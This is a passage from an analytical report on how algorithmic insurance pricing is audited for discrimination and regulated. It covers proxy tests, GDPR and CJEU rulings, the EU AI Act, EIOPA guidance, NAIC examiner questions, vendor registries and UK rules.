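Outsiders can test an engine without seeing its code by sending it carefully chosen applications. Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues (2025), in *Testing software for non-discrimination*, submitted 7,680 quote requests to a popular Italian comparison site in January 2024 and compared the prices for drivers who differed in only one respect. They also sent some identical requests twice, and 98% of those pairs got prices within €5 of each other, so chance explains very little of what they found.

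The cheapest quote for a driver born in Morocco was typically €125 higher than for an otherwise identical driver born in Milan. For a driver born in China, the difference was €103. Whether the driver was male or female typically made no difference to the cheapest quote. The driver's profile also affected how many quotes came back, so comparing prices alone would miss cases where an insurer declined to quote.

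According to Rondina and colleagues, EU rules forbid surcharges based on nationality. Birthplace differs from nationality, since someone born in Casablanca may be an Italian citizen, but a charge for being born abroad will fall mainly on foreigners. The researchers had no claims data, so they couldn't check whether birthplace predicts claims. Their audit shows that birthplace affects the price, but not that two groups pay different prices for the same risk.

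To test that, an auditor has to compare people with equal expected costs. Huang and Hooker tried this with car insurance quotes that journalists had collected in 2017 from 34 Illinois insurers. The average premium was $482 in zip codes where at least half the residents were not white, and $356 elsewhere. Premiums were 35.5% higher in the first group, but claims costs were only 11.6% higher by the state's figures. After allowing for claims costs and for whether the zip code was in Chicago, Huang and Hooker estimated a gap of between $34 and $158 a year, depending on the insurer.

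Under their test, an insurer passes only if the data give positive evidence that the gap is small. With too little data, the result is "insufficient information", whereas the insurer would pass an ordinary significance test. To pass, an insurer had to keep the gap below 5% of the average premium ($18.51) and the ratio between the two groups' prices below 1.25. All 34 insurers failed. The one with the smallest gap charged about 9% more in minority areas and would have passed on the ratio alone, so for some insurers the result depended on the choice of limit.

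The quotes were all for one imaginary driver, a 30-year-old teacher with excellent credit, and the claims costs dated from 2012 to 2014. The costs and the racial mix were averages for whole zip codes. The insurance industry objected that the state's figure is a poor substitute for each insurer's own estimate of risk. Huang and Hooker accept these limits and present the results to illustrate the method, not to judge any insurer.

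Using the insurer's own estimates would remove that objection, but the test would then miss errors in those estimates. If the insurer's model overestimates one group's claims by €50, that group will pay more, and the test will still show equal prices for equal expected costs. Actual claims would eventually reveal the mistake. If two groups both pay €500 on average, but claims average €350 in one and €300 in the other, their loss ratios are 70% and 60%, and the second group is paying too much. The insurer has no claims data for people it refused, so this check can't cover them.

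### When a permitted factor replaces a forbidden one

An insurer can leave ethnicity out of its pricing engine and still charge one ethnic group more than another on average. Suppose the engine adds €50 for customers who pay monthly, and 70% of one ethnic group pay monthly but only 20% of another do. The first group then pays €25 more on average ((0.7 − 0.2) × €50). If monthly payers claim more, part or all of the €50 reflects the cost of their claims. But if they claim more only because of some difference between the two groups, paying monthly is a proxy for ethnicity.

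Regulators in Washington State moved to restrict or ban insurance scores based on credit records because of a similar concern, according to *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025). Banning one factor may not be enough because, as Swedloff warns, an algorithm can easily find a combination of permitted factors that correlates with the forbidden one, even if nobody at the insurer intends it.

The usual test for a proxy is to estimate the suspect factor's effect with and without the protected group in the calculation. If including the group shrinks the effect, the factor was partly standing in for the group. Huang and Hooker applied this test to the effect of local claims costs on the Illinois premiums. The standard statistical formula flagged no insurers, because it treats the two estimates as independent even though they come from the same prices. With a corrected formula, the change was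 statistically significant for all 34 insurers, and for 16 it exceeded 10%, a threshold the researchers chose themselves.

But this test can miss the most obvious kind of proxy when it is applied to prices. If the engine that adds €50 for paying monthly uses nothing else to set prices, paying monthly explains every difference in price. Adding ethnicity to the calculation then changes nothing, and the test finds no proxy. An auditor would have to use claims instead of prices. If monthly payers cost €50 more in claims before the auditor allows for ethnicity, but only €10 more afterwards, most of the charge was a proxy for ethnicity.

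Auditors often have to guess people's ethnicity. American auditors commonly do this by combining a person's surname with the racial mix of their neighbourhood. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, show how wrong guesses mix the groups together, which can make a price gap look smaller than it is. Suppose a minority pays €50 more than the majority. If 80% of the people the auditor labels as minority belong to it, and so do 5% of the people labelled as majority, the measured gap is €50 × (0.80 − 0.05), or €37.50. Using North Carolina voter records and zip-code premiums, Xin and colleagues found that an audit can also overstate the gap, because wrong guesses are more common in some kinds of neighbourhood than others.

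None of these tests shows what anyone intended or which firm introduced the difference. An unfair gap in final prices could come from the insurer's cost model, its commercial adjustments or a score it bought. The insurer can narrow down the source by running the test on both the risk premium and the quote. Testing only the cost model isn't enough, because Huang and Hooker cite earlier research showing that price adjustments can undo the cost model's fairness.

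### What the customer can demand

In the EU, the driver's main rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A firm relying on the contract or on consent must at least let the person give her point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records. Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

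These rights assume that a single firm makes the decision and knows how it was made. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) heard a case where this wasn't true. A lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked SCHUFA about its data on her, it gave her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its clients made the decisions.

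In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit agency's production of a credit score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the agency would owe the customer no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender generally couldn't give her one because it didn't have the information.

The driver with the €620 premium is close to that gap. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The driver's score raised her price by €120 but didn't determine whether she got cover. Her vendor could argue that her insurer didn't draw strongly on the score because it was only one factor among several. A court would also have to decide whether €120 affects her significantly. Her case would be stronger if the insurer refused everyone with a score above 65.

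The second ruling concerns what an explanation must contain. An Austrian phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the press release, CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough. It may be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. A firm that claims a trade secret must show the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

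By that standard, the insurer could tell the driver that she would have paid €500 with last year's score. The vendor could usefully add that its old model would have given her a score of 42 this year.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also gives people a right to a clear explanation of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, which in insurance are those that assess risks and set prices for individuals' life and health cover, so it wouldn't apply to a car policy. The firm using the system must give the explanation, so a life insurer would have to explain a decision it had based partly on a vendor's model, and would need the vendor's help to do it well.

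Britain loosened its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Firms no longer need one of the three exceptions for most automated decisions, although tighter limits remain for sensitive data. They must still tell people about significant automated decisions and let them comment, contest the result and have a person intervene. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was meaningfully involved, so the rules should still cover refusals that an employee approves in a batch without reading them.

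In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires an insurer that refuses cover or charges more because of a consumer report to notify the customer and name the agency that supplied the report. The customer can then get a free copy and dispute mistakes. The notice must also state that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a new customer's price counts as an increase if it is higher than it would have been without the credit report. An insurer therefore also has to work out the price without the report to know whom to notify.

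This gives an American driver a practical way to check her file for somebody else's trips. It helps less if the vendor changes its model, because her file would contain no mistake to dispute.

### Who has to answer for the price

Each firm in the chain knows something different about the driver's premium.

| Firm | What it controls | What it can tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Acceptance rules, prices, choice of vendor | How much the score changed her premium |
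| Agent or broker | Advice, and the facts it enters for her | What it told the insurer |
| Comparison site | The questions and the ranking | Which answers it sent, and to whom |
| Data vendor | Matching data to people, and the scoring model | Why her score changed |

An agent usually acts for the insurer, so the insurer is generally responsible for the agent's mistakes. A broker usually acts for the customer, so if a broker types the wrong mileage, the customer may have to settle the matter with the insurer first and then claim against the broker.

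Whether the delivery driver from the earlier sections misrepresented anything depends partly on the questions in the comparison site's form. In Britain, consumers have to take reasonable care not to misrepresent the facts when they buy insurance, but since a 2012 Act they don't have to volunteer information that nobody asked for. If the form has no question about deliveries, she hasn't misrepresented anything, though her policy may still exclude delivery work. If an AI agent filled in the form and chose a false answer, a court might have to decide whether trusting the agent counted as reasonable care.

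Swiss Re warns that automation obscures individual accountability. The obvious reply is that a licensed insurer is responsible for the policies it issues, whatever software it uses. The Australian pricing cases support this. Courts fined IAL and RACQ millions of dollars for breaking discount promises, even though software had calculated the premiums.

But some of IAL's staff had known about the problem, and it never reached the board. The court could identify the company responsible without finding one person whose job was to stop the problem, which is closer to what Swiss Re fears. An insurer can deal with this by naming an employee who is responsible for each model and can switch it off.

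The reply also works less well when the fault lies with another firm. The order against General Motors, for example, did not require any insurer to recalculate a premium. An insurer that accepts full responsibility for the €620 can refund the driver, but it can't correct the vendor's score, and the next insurer she tries may buy the same score.

It is even harder to find out who is responsible for a refusal. A driver who uses a comparison site sees the insurers that quoted and may never learn which ones refused. A licensed insurer is responsible for each refusal, but the driver has no policy or letter from it, so she doesn't know whom to ask. The comparison site has a list of the brands that received her details, so it could show her which ones declined and how to contact them.

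For customers who do get a price, the insurer could settle most of this in its contract with the vendor. The vendor would have to warn the insurer before changing the model, rescore disputed cases under the old version, and explain any large change within a fixed time. Until the explanation arrived, the insurer could charge the driver last year's €500. That would cost the insurer at most €120 on her policy and give it a reason to press the vendor for an answer. The insurer has far more influence over the vendor than she does.

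## What insurance and AI rules require

Few rules require insurers to put those terms in their vendor contracts, so insurers that include them usually do so by choice. The existing rules apply at different stages. Many American states examine a car insurer's prices before or soon after they take effect. EU supervisors mostly look at how an insurer manages its software, while British regulators concentrate on the prices customers pay and the managers responsible for them.

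### Approval before use

Most American states require car and home insurers to file their rates with the regulator, including the rating factors and the formula that combines them. In a prior-approval state such as California, the insurer must wait for approval before using new rates. In many other states, it can use them once it has filed them, and the regulator can object later. Rates usually must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory, and the insurer must charge each customer the price the filed formula gives.

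Rate-filing rules make it hard to use software that keeps adjusting prices to the market. In a prior-approval state, an insurer using the reinforcement learner that Treetanthiploet and colleagues tested would need new approval each time the software changed its prices. Several states, starting with Maryland in 2014, have also told insurers not to charge people more for being unlikely to shop around.

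The wait for approval also delays price corrections. In the earlier example, an insurer facing nine competitors lost about €23 a policy to the winner's curse. If it sells 1,000 policies a day and waits 60 days for permission to charge more, it loses about another €1.4 million.

A person at the state's insurance department can read the formula and may spot a rule that customers can't see. For instance, Insurance Australia Limited's limit on price decreases would probably have appeared in an American filing. But the department doesn't read applications, so it would not find the delivery driver.

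Approving a model also doesn't settle what the insurer may connect to it. Edin Imsirovic of the credit-rating agency AM Best made this point to American regulators in August 2026, according to the minutes in NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026). He cited British government tests in which AI models did 59% better on simulated cyberattacks when given ten times the computing budget, without any retraining. An insurer could similarly give an underwriting agent more tools or wider permissions without changing the model the regulator examined.

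In the EU, the Solvency II Directive generally stops member states from requiring advance approval of premiums. British car insurers don't need approval either, which is why their staff can change prices during the day. American states also tend to exempt large business risks from filing, so an algorithm that follows a lead insurer's price for a warehouse would rarely need advance approval.

### The AI Act's duties in life and health insurance

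In insurance, the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply only to life and health cover for individuals. They were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027.

Article 14 requires the provider, the firm that develops the system or sells it under its own name, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it runs. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Article 26 requires the deployer, here the life or health insurer, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. An insurer that builds its own system has both sets of duties.

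Neither article requires a person to approve each application. The Act does require two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it in some biometric identification, so its drafters could have written a similar rule for insurance. A life insurer could presumably comply with people on the loop, as long as they can intervene in time. The Act sets no limit on how many decisions one person may oversee. If one trained employee oversaw 2,000 in an eight-hour day, she would have about 14 seconds for each.

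Before first using such a system, the insurer must assess its effects on people's fundamental rights and describe how staff will oversee it. The insurer must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if another law requires it. If a health insurance customer asks about her price at her first annual renewal, those six months will already have passed.

The duties are weakest where another firm supplies the facts. A deployer must ensure that the system's input data are relevant and representative, but only to the extent that it controls them. It controls its own application form but may have little control over a record that another company's software sends in reply to a request. The Act does place some duties on suppliers. A vendor that sells a finished life underwriting system has a provider's duties, and a firm that supplies a component must agree in writing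 with the provider on what information and technical help it will give.

### What EIOPA accepts as oversight

EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) is the main guidance for car, home and most other insurance in the EU. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI, without adding new requirements.

EIOPA expects an insurer to assess how much harm a system could do, then choose controls in proportion. The criteria include the number of customers affected, the sensitivity of the data, how far the system acts on its own, and whether the law makes the cover compulsory. Most of these criteria call for stronger controls on an automatic car pricing engine, since it sets prices for thousands of people who must buy insurance to drive. EIOPA would expect very little oversight of a system with very little effect on customers or the firm.

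The section on human oversight is mostly a list of jobs.

| Who | What EIOPA expects |
|---|---|
| Board | Know how the firm uses AI and what could go wrong, set policy, and take responsibility for its overall use |
| Compliance and audit staff | Verify that the firm's use of AI is legal |
| Data protection officer | Verify that the systems process personal data legally |
| Actuaries | Control the systems within their remit, which includes giving an opinion on underwriting policy |

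The insurer must train staff, write down who does what and when to escalate a problem, and set guardrails. It may also appoint an AI officer or a committee. None of these people has to see an application. The insurer can outsource some of the oversight, but not the responsibility, so it could buy a score from one company and pay another to check it.

A board member who understands the risks of automatic pricing may well insist on better controls. But she is much further from the individual case than an analyst watching daily results, and EIOPA lets the insurer decide how many such analysts it needs.

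The opinion also allows an insurer to use human oversight to compensate for a system it can't fully explain, if no suitable alternative exists. This is hard to reconcile with the evidence on reviewers. Unlike the hotline workers who had spoken to callers, an overseer who can't tell why an engine produced a price may have no other information, which would make the engine's mistakes hard to find. The guardrails EIOPA suggests for the same situation are more promising, because a cap on premiums works even when nobody understands the model.

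An insurer should hold the data it buys to the same standards of completeness, accuracy and suitability as the data it collects itself. For the General Motors data, that would mean asking whether the person whose premium was affected had driven the recorded trips. If a vendor cites intellectual property and refuses to give enough information, the insurer should make up for the gap with contract terms, outside audits or its own tests.

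EIOPA also wants records that would let someone reproduce a model. Its examples for riskier systems include the code, the training data and the seeds of the random number generator. The examples cover the model and the staff who built it, but not the reply a data vendor sent when a particular driver requested a quote. The insurer would also need that reply to explain the quote.

The fairness provisions leave insurers even more choice. The opinion lists several measures of fairness and warns that some conflict with charging equal prices for equal risks. Suppose an insurer refuses anyone whose expected claims exceed a limit, and this excludes 10% of one group and 15% of another. To equalise the refusal rates, it would have to accept some people and refuse others with the same expected claims. Each insurer may pick the measure that suits its business, so a supervisor may be unable to compare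 two insurers' results.

EIOPA plans to look at how national supervisors are handling all this two years after publication, which means August 2027.

### Testing results in Colorado and New York

Colorado passed a law in 2021 that bars insurers from using outside consumer data, algorithms or predictive models in ways that unfairly discriminate by race and other protected characteristics. Mondaq's *AI Regulation In Insurance* calls Colorado the only state to have imposed new requirements through legislation. The state adopted governance rules for life insurers in 2023 and extended them to car and health insurers in 2025.

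A separate Colorado draft from 2023 proposed a numerical test for life insurance, but the state had not adopted it by late 2025. Insurers would estimate applicants' race from their names and addresses, then compare approval rates and premiums by race. A statistically significant gap of five percentage points in approvals, or 5% in premium rates, would lead to further testing of the data behind it.

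A fixed threshold gives insurers and examiners a common standard, but the result depends on how well the insurer guesses race. With the error rates in the earlier example, a true gap of six points would appear as 4.5, and the insurer would pass.

New York's insurance department took a different approach in a circular of July 2024. An insurer that uses AI or outside consumer data in underwriting or pricing should assess whether the results fall disproportionately on a protected group. If they do, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair reason, and should then look for a less discriminatory method that meets the same need. An insurer can therefore justify a large gap, but should look for a less discriminatory method even when the gap is small. The circular sets out the department's reading of existing law and holds insurers responsible for tools they buy.

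Elsewhere, the main document is the model bulletin on AI that the NAIC adopted in December 2023. It calls for insurers to maintain a written programme for governing AI, including checks on vendors, and describes what a regulator may ask to see. Roughly half the states have adopted it, according to Mondaq. The bulletin encourages testing but sets no numerical standard, so an insurer can have all the required documents and still use a badly biased model.

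### Examining the human reviewer

In 2026 the NAIC worked on a set of questions to help examiners look behind those documents. The NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026) describes how twelve states tested the questions from March to September, some during routine examinations of insurers' finances or treatment of customers. Legal 500's *NAIC Releases Version 7.0 Of Its AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* (2026) covers the revised draft, which the working group planned to propose for adoption at the NAIC's 14 to 17 November meeting.

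The draft goes further than EIOPA's opinion on what counts as useful human review. It says examiners should consider whether the reviewer has real authority to reverse, change or escalate a decision, and whether she ever uses it. They should also consider whether she is qualified to judge the tool's performance, and whether the review is designed to give her a fair chance of catching errors. A doctor who signs a batch of 1,000 denials may have both the authority and the qualifications, so examiners would find the problem by looking at how the review is designed.

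According to NAIC minutes, Imsirovic told regulators that insurers' most consistent answer about governance is that a human is in the loop. He said he mostly hears this in conversation and has seen little documentation of it. He suggested that regulators ask insurers for an actual case in which a person challenged a result, changed it or stopped the process. He also thought that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence of control.

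The draft suggests override and escalation rates as evidence that review works. Override rates are ambiguous, so an examiner would learn more from the results of tests with planted errors. A single successful override proves even less than a rate, because an insurer could choose it from thousands of cases.

Insurers also won some changes. According to Legal 500, the new draft drops a question about testing for proxy relationships and another specifically about AI agents. It also lets regulators leave out simple statistical formulas, rule-based systems and other fixed calculations, on the grounds that rate filings already provide enough oversight of them.

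That argument is reasonable for a car insurer in a state that examines filings closely. It is weaker in life insurance, where states generally don't approve premiums. Fixed calculations also caused the misplaced price floors in Australia, and a filing might state the correct order of steps while the software ran them in reverse. EIOPA notes that European insurance law requires adequate controls on mathematical models whether or not they count as AI.

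The governance questions do not create duties, and the minutes in NAIC (2026) mention proposed wording that says they are not intended to create new requirements. Even so, *NAIC's 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks* (Hilton, 2025) reported that trade groups heavily criticised an earlier version. The groups may expect a question that examiners ask everywhere to become a requirement in practice.

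California's insurance department is surveying consumers, insurers and researchers about AI and planned a public workshop for 15 December 2026, according to NewsBreak's *California Insurance Commissioner Lara Launches Statewide Effort to Establish Consumer Safeguards* (2026).

### Prices and named managers in Britain

British regulators have no separate AI rulebook for insurers. The FCA, which regulates how financial firms treat customers, said in September 2025 that it did not plan to write one and would rely on its existing rules.

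Under the senior managers regime, which has covered insurers since December 2018, a firm must give named executives responsibility for its main activities. If the firm breaks a rule, the regulators can act against the responsible executive if she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. This addresses Swiss Re's worry about accountability more directly than a list of committees does. Under such a regime, the staff at Insurance Australia Limited who knew about the discount problem would have had an obvious person to tell, although they might not have told her, or she might not have acted.

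It is less clear what counts as reasonable steps when the executive relies on a model she can't inspect. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the regulators' wait-and-see approach to AI. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of the year on how the consumer rules apply and what senior managers must do to satisfy themselves about AI systems.

The FCA's other rules mostly concern results. Insurers must check that their products offer fair value, meaning that the price is reasonable relative to the benefits. The renewal-price rule behind Direct Line's refunds is unusually easy to enforce, because a regulator can compare the new-customer and renewal prices without anyone explaining the model. The rule applies equally to a fixed table and a neural network. But it covers only one kind of unfairness, and an engine that overcharges new and renewing customers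 equally would comply with it.

In Truran and Khan's 2026 letter, the PRA addressed AI and warned about reliance on outside suppliers. The Treasury can also place critical suppliers to the financial system under direct supervision. That power is aimed at failures that could threaten financial stability, so it is unlikely to cover a roof score that is wrong about 2,000 houses.

### Regulating the vendors

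American regulators have tried to regulate vendors directly. Officials from five states wrote a first draft that would have covered every kind of insurance (NAIC, 2025). Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Fall Meeting Update* reports that vendors would have had to register with state insurance departments before insurers could use their products. By March 2026, the regulators had agreed to start with a governance-focused registry covering only pricing and underwriting, according to NAIC's *Meeting Summary Report* (2026).

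The current version, NAIC's *Regulatory Framework for Third-Party Data and Model Vendors* (2026), dates from July. It covers property and casualty insurance, which includes car, home and most business cover. Registration would be voluntary. A vendor that registers would describe its models, its data sources and how it corrects mistakes. It would promise to answer regulators' questions within set times and explain how consumers can see and correct their records. Each year, a senior leader with technical expertise would have to attest that the vendor's products comply with insurance law in every state where insurers use them.

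Registration is voluntary, but if an insurer uses a vendor's model, a regulator can still request the model as part of the insurer's filing or directly from the vendor. If the vendor refuses, the regulator may bar insurers from using the model in that state. For a vendor that sells mainly to insurers, the risk of a ban could matter more than the registry.

The draft would help in the case of the driver whose renewal rose to €620 because a vendor had changed its scoring model. The vendor would report a material change to the registry, but not to her insurer, and regulators could ask for details if the change seemed likely to affect customers. The insurer would still have to validate the model itself and use its contract to get the information it needs. The examiners' questions complement the draft by covering how an insurer learns about such changes.

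The definitions of a vendor seem to include a carmaker that sells trip records to a data broker, since they cover companies that collect or distribute data for use in pricing. They exclude firms that have an insurance licence, so an insurer that sold pricing software to its competitors might not count as a vendor.

Alston & Bird, a law firm, notes that the registry is not meant to be a licensing system or to relieve insurers of their own checks. Mondaq reports that the working group may produce a model law in 2026 or 2027, which states could choose to enact.

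### Do regulators need new rules?

Insurers objected strongly to compulsory vendor registration. Writing for the American Council of Life Insurers, Gyger and Bayerle (2026) argue in *Third-Party Regulatory Framework Exposure* that it is unnecessary because insurers are already ultimately responsible for obeying the law. They know of no insurance code that would allow it. They also expect general technology companies to stop selling to insurers rather than accept extra rules, which would hurt small insurers most because they have the least power to make a vendor register.

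In a letter from the same consultation, the American Property Casualty Insurance Association complained that the definitions were so broad they might include a free internet search. It also argued that vendors can't reasonably let consumers see and correct their records, because vendors generally don't deal with consumers or know who an insurer's customers are.

The objection about legal authority is strong, because the NAIC is an association of regulators and can't give states new powers by publishing a framework. Its July draft acknowledges that some states can't approve a vendor's model separately from an insurer's rates, and that some may need new laws to keep vendors' information confidential.

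The argument about correcting records is much weaker. LexisNexis could identify Kenn Dahl well enough to send him 258 pages about his driving. A company that sells roof scores may have no system for sending people their records, but it could build one because it has the address of every roof it scores.

Consumer advocates have long said that existing practice gives too much weight to process. The Center for Economic Justice, an American advocacy group, urged the NAIC to require tests of what happens to consumers instead of relying on insurers' descriptions of their governance. The General Motors case supports part of this argument. Existing law already made insurers responsible for the prices they set with the data, but that did little to protect drivers from a file they didn't know about. GM sold the data for years and stopped in the month that Hill's newspaper report appeared.

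The case doesn't show that a registry would have worked better. A vendor could have described its governance accurately and still received data from drivers who never agreed to share it, unless a regulator asked where the consent came from.

The American InsurTech Council warns that a heavy registration system would impose fixed costs that only large vendors could afford, leaving the market dependent on a few of them. It says that more than half the states already let vendors file models directly, and suggests that the others do the same.

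This could make pricing errors more alike. In the earlier example, six insurers bought a fire model with an error of 8% and added independent errors of 6%, so the error in their average price was 8.4%. If three of them had used a second vendor with an independent error of the same size, it would have been

$$\sqrt{\frac{8^2}{2} + \frac{6^2}{6}} \approx 6.2\%$$

A rule that drove the second vendor out of business would therefore raise the error from 6.2% to 8.4%, unless it also improved the surviving model. The council represents technology firms that would bear the costs, and it doesn't estimate how many would leave. The July draft partly addresses this concern by making registration voluntary, but small vendors would still have to respond when a regulator asked for their models.

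Not every insurer opposed the idea. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association said it shared the regulators' interest in a more consistent framework and supported keeping insurers accountable, but it asked for a narrower scope.

### Enforcement under older laws

The penalties and refunds in the General Motors, Australian and Direct Line cases were based on privacy, consumer protection and pricing rules, not AI-specific rules. In January 2025, Texas also sued the insurer Allstate and its data subsidiary Arity, alleging that they had collected people's location data through phone apps without proper consent and used it in insurance. None of these cases depended on whether a person had properly overseen the software.

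A case on that ground would be difficult to bring today. The AI Act's duties on life and health insurers begin in December 2027, and only then could breaches lead to fines, of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. A national supervisor that thought a car insurer had ignored EIOPA's opinion would have to show a breach of the underlying insurance law. The American examiners' questions are optional, so if an insurer's reviewer failed all of their tests, a state would still need to find a violation of its existing law on matters such as unfair discrimination.

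Enforcement of this kind works best when a customer can point to a broken promise, such as a missing discount. The delivery driver's insurer never promised that someone would ask about her evening job.

### Rules for one firm and effects among many

Nearly all these rules take one firm as their unit.

| Rule | Insurer's own model | Vendor's data or model | Several insurers' algorithms together |
|---|---|---|---|
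| US rate filing | Yes, mainly car and home | Through the insurer, sometimes directly | No |
| EU AI Act | Life and health | Yes, if the vendor provides the system or a component | No |
| EIOPA's opinion | Most other insurance | Through the insurer | Only technical connections between systems |
| UK conduct rules | Through prices and named managers | Mostly through the insurer | No |
| NAIC vendor draft | No new duty | Voluntary registration, with possible bans | Shows which insurers share a vendor |

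A regulator can examine the prices in every insurer's rate filing and still miss the winner's curse. In the earlier simulation with ten insurers, a regulator who checked each filing separately could find all ten adequate, even though the loss ratio would be 83% instead of 70%.

Competition law applies to several firms at once, but mainly to agreements among them. Insurers that agreed to keep prices high through a shared supplier would break it. But if their separately designed programs learned to avoid price cuts, an authority would struggle to identify any agreement. Rate filings have mixed effects on such coordination. They are often public, which lets insurers study each other's formulas, but the wait for approval slows retaliation against a rival that cuts its price.

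One paragraph of EIOPA's opinion comes close to addressing machine-to-machine decisions. It says that an insurer testing an AI system should assess possible connections to other AI systems through software interfaces, because these could affect the system's security and performance. That would cover a vendor's score arriving in the wrong format, but not a case where an insurer's engine works perfectly and its competitors all respond to its prices.

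The NAIC's registry could do more about shared errors, because it would show regulators which insurers had bought which vendor's data or models. Imsirovic explained that each insurer may see only its own dependence on a provider, while one weakness there can affect many insurers at once (NAIC's minutes). But the registry would include only vendors that chose to register, and as drafted it would not show how much premium depended on each model.

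A state that holds every car insurer's filed formula could also run the same 10,000 invented drivers through all the formulas, find the kinds of driver for whom one insurer is far cheaper than the rest, and ask that insurer what the others might know that it doesn't. No single insurer has the data to do this. For scores that come from vendors, the state would have to invent plausible values or get the vendors' models. The test would also fail to distinguish the delivery driver from other drivers unless at least one insurer asked about deliveries on its form.
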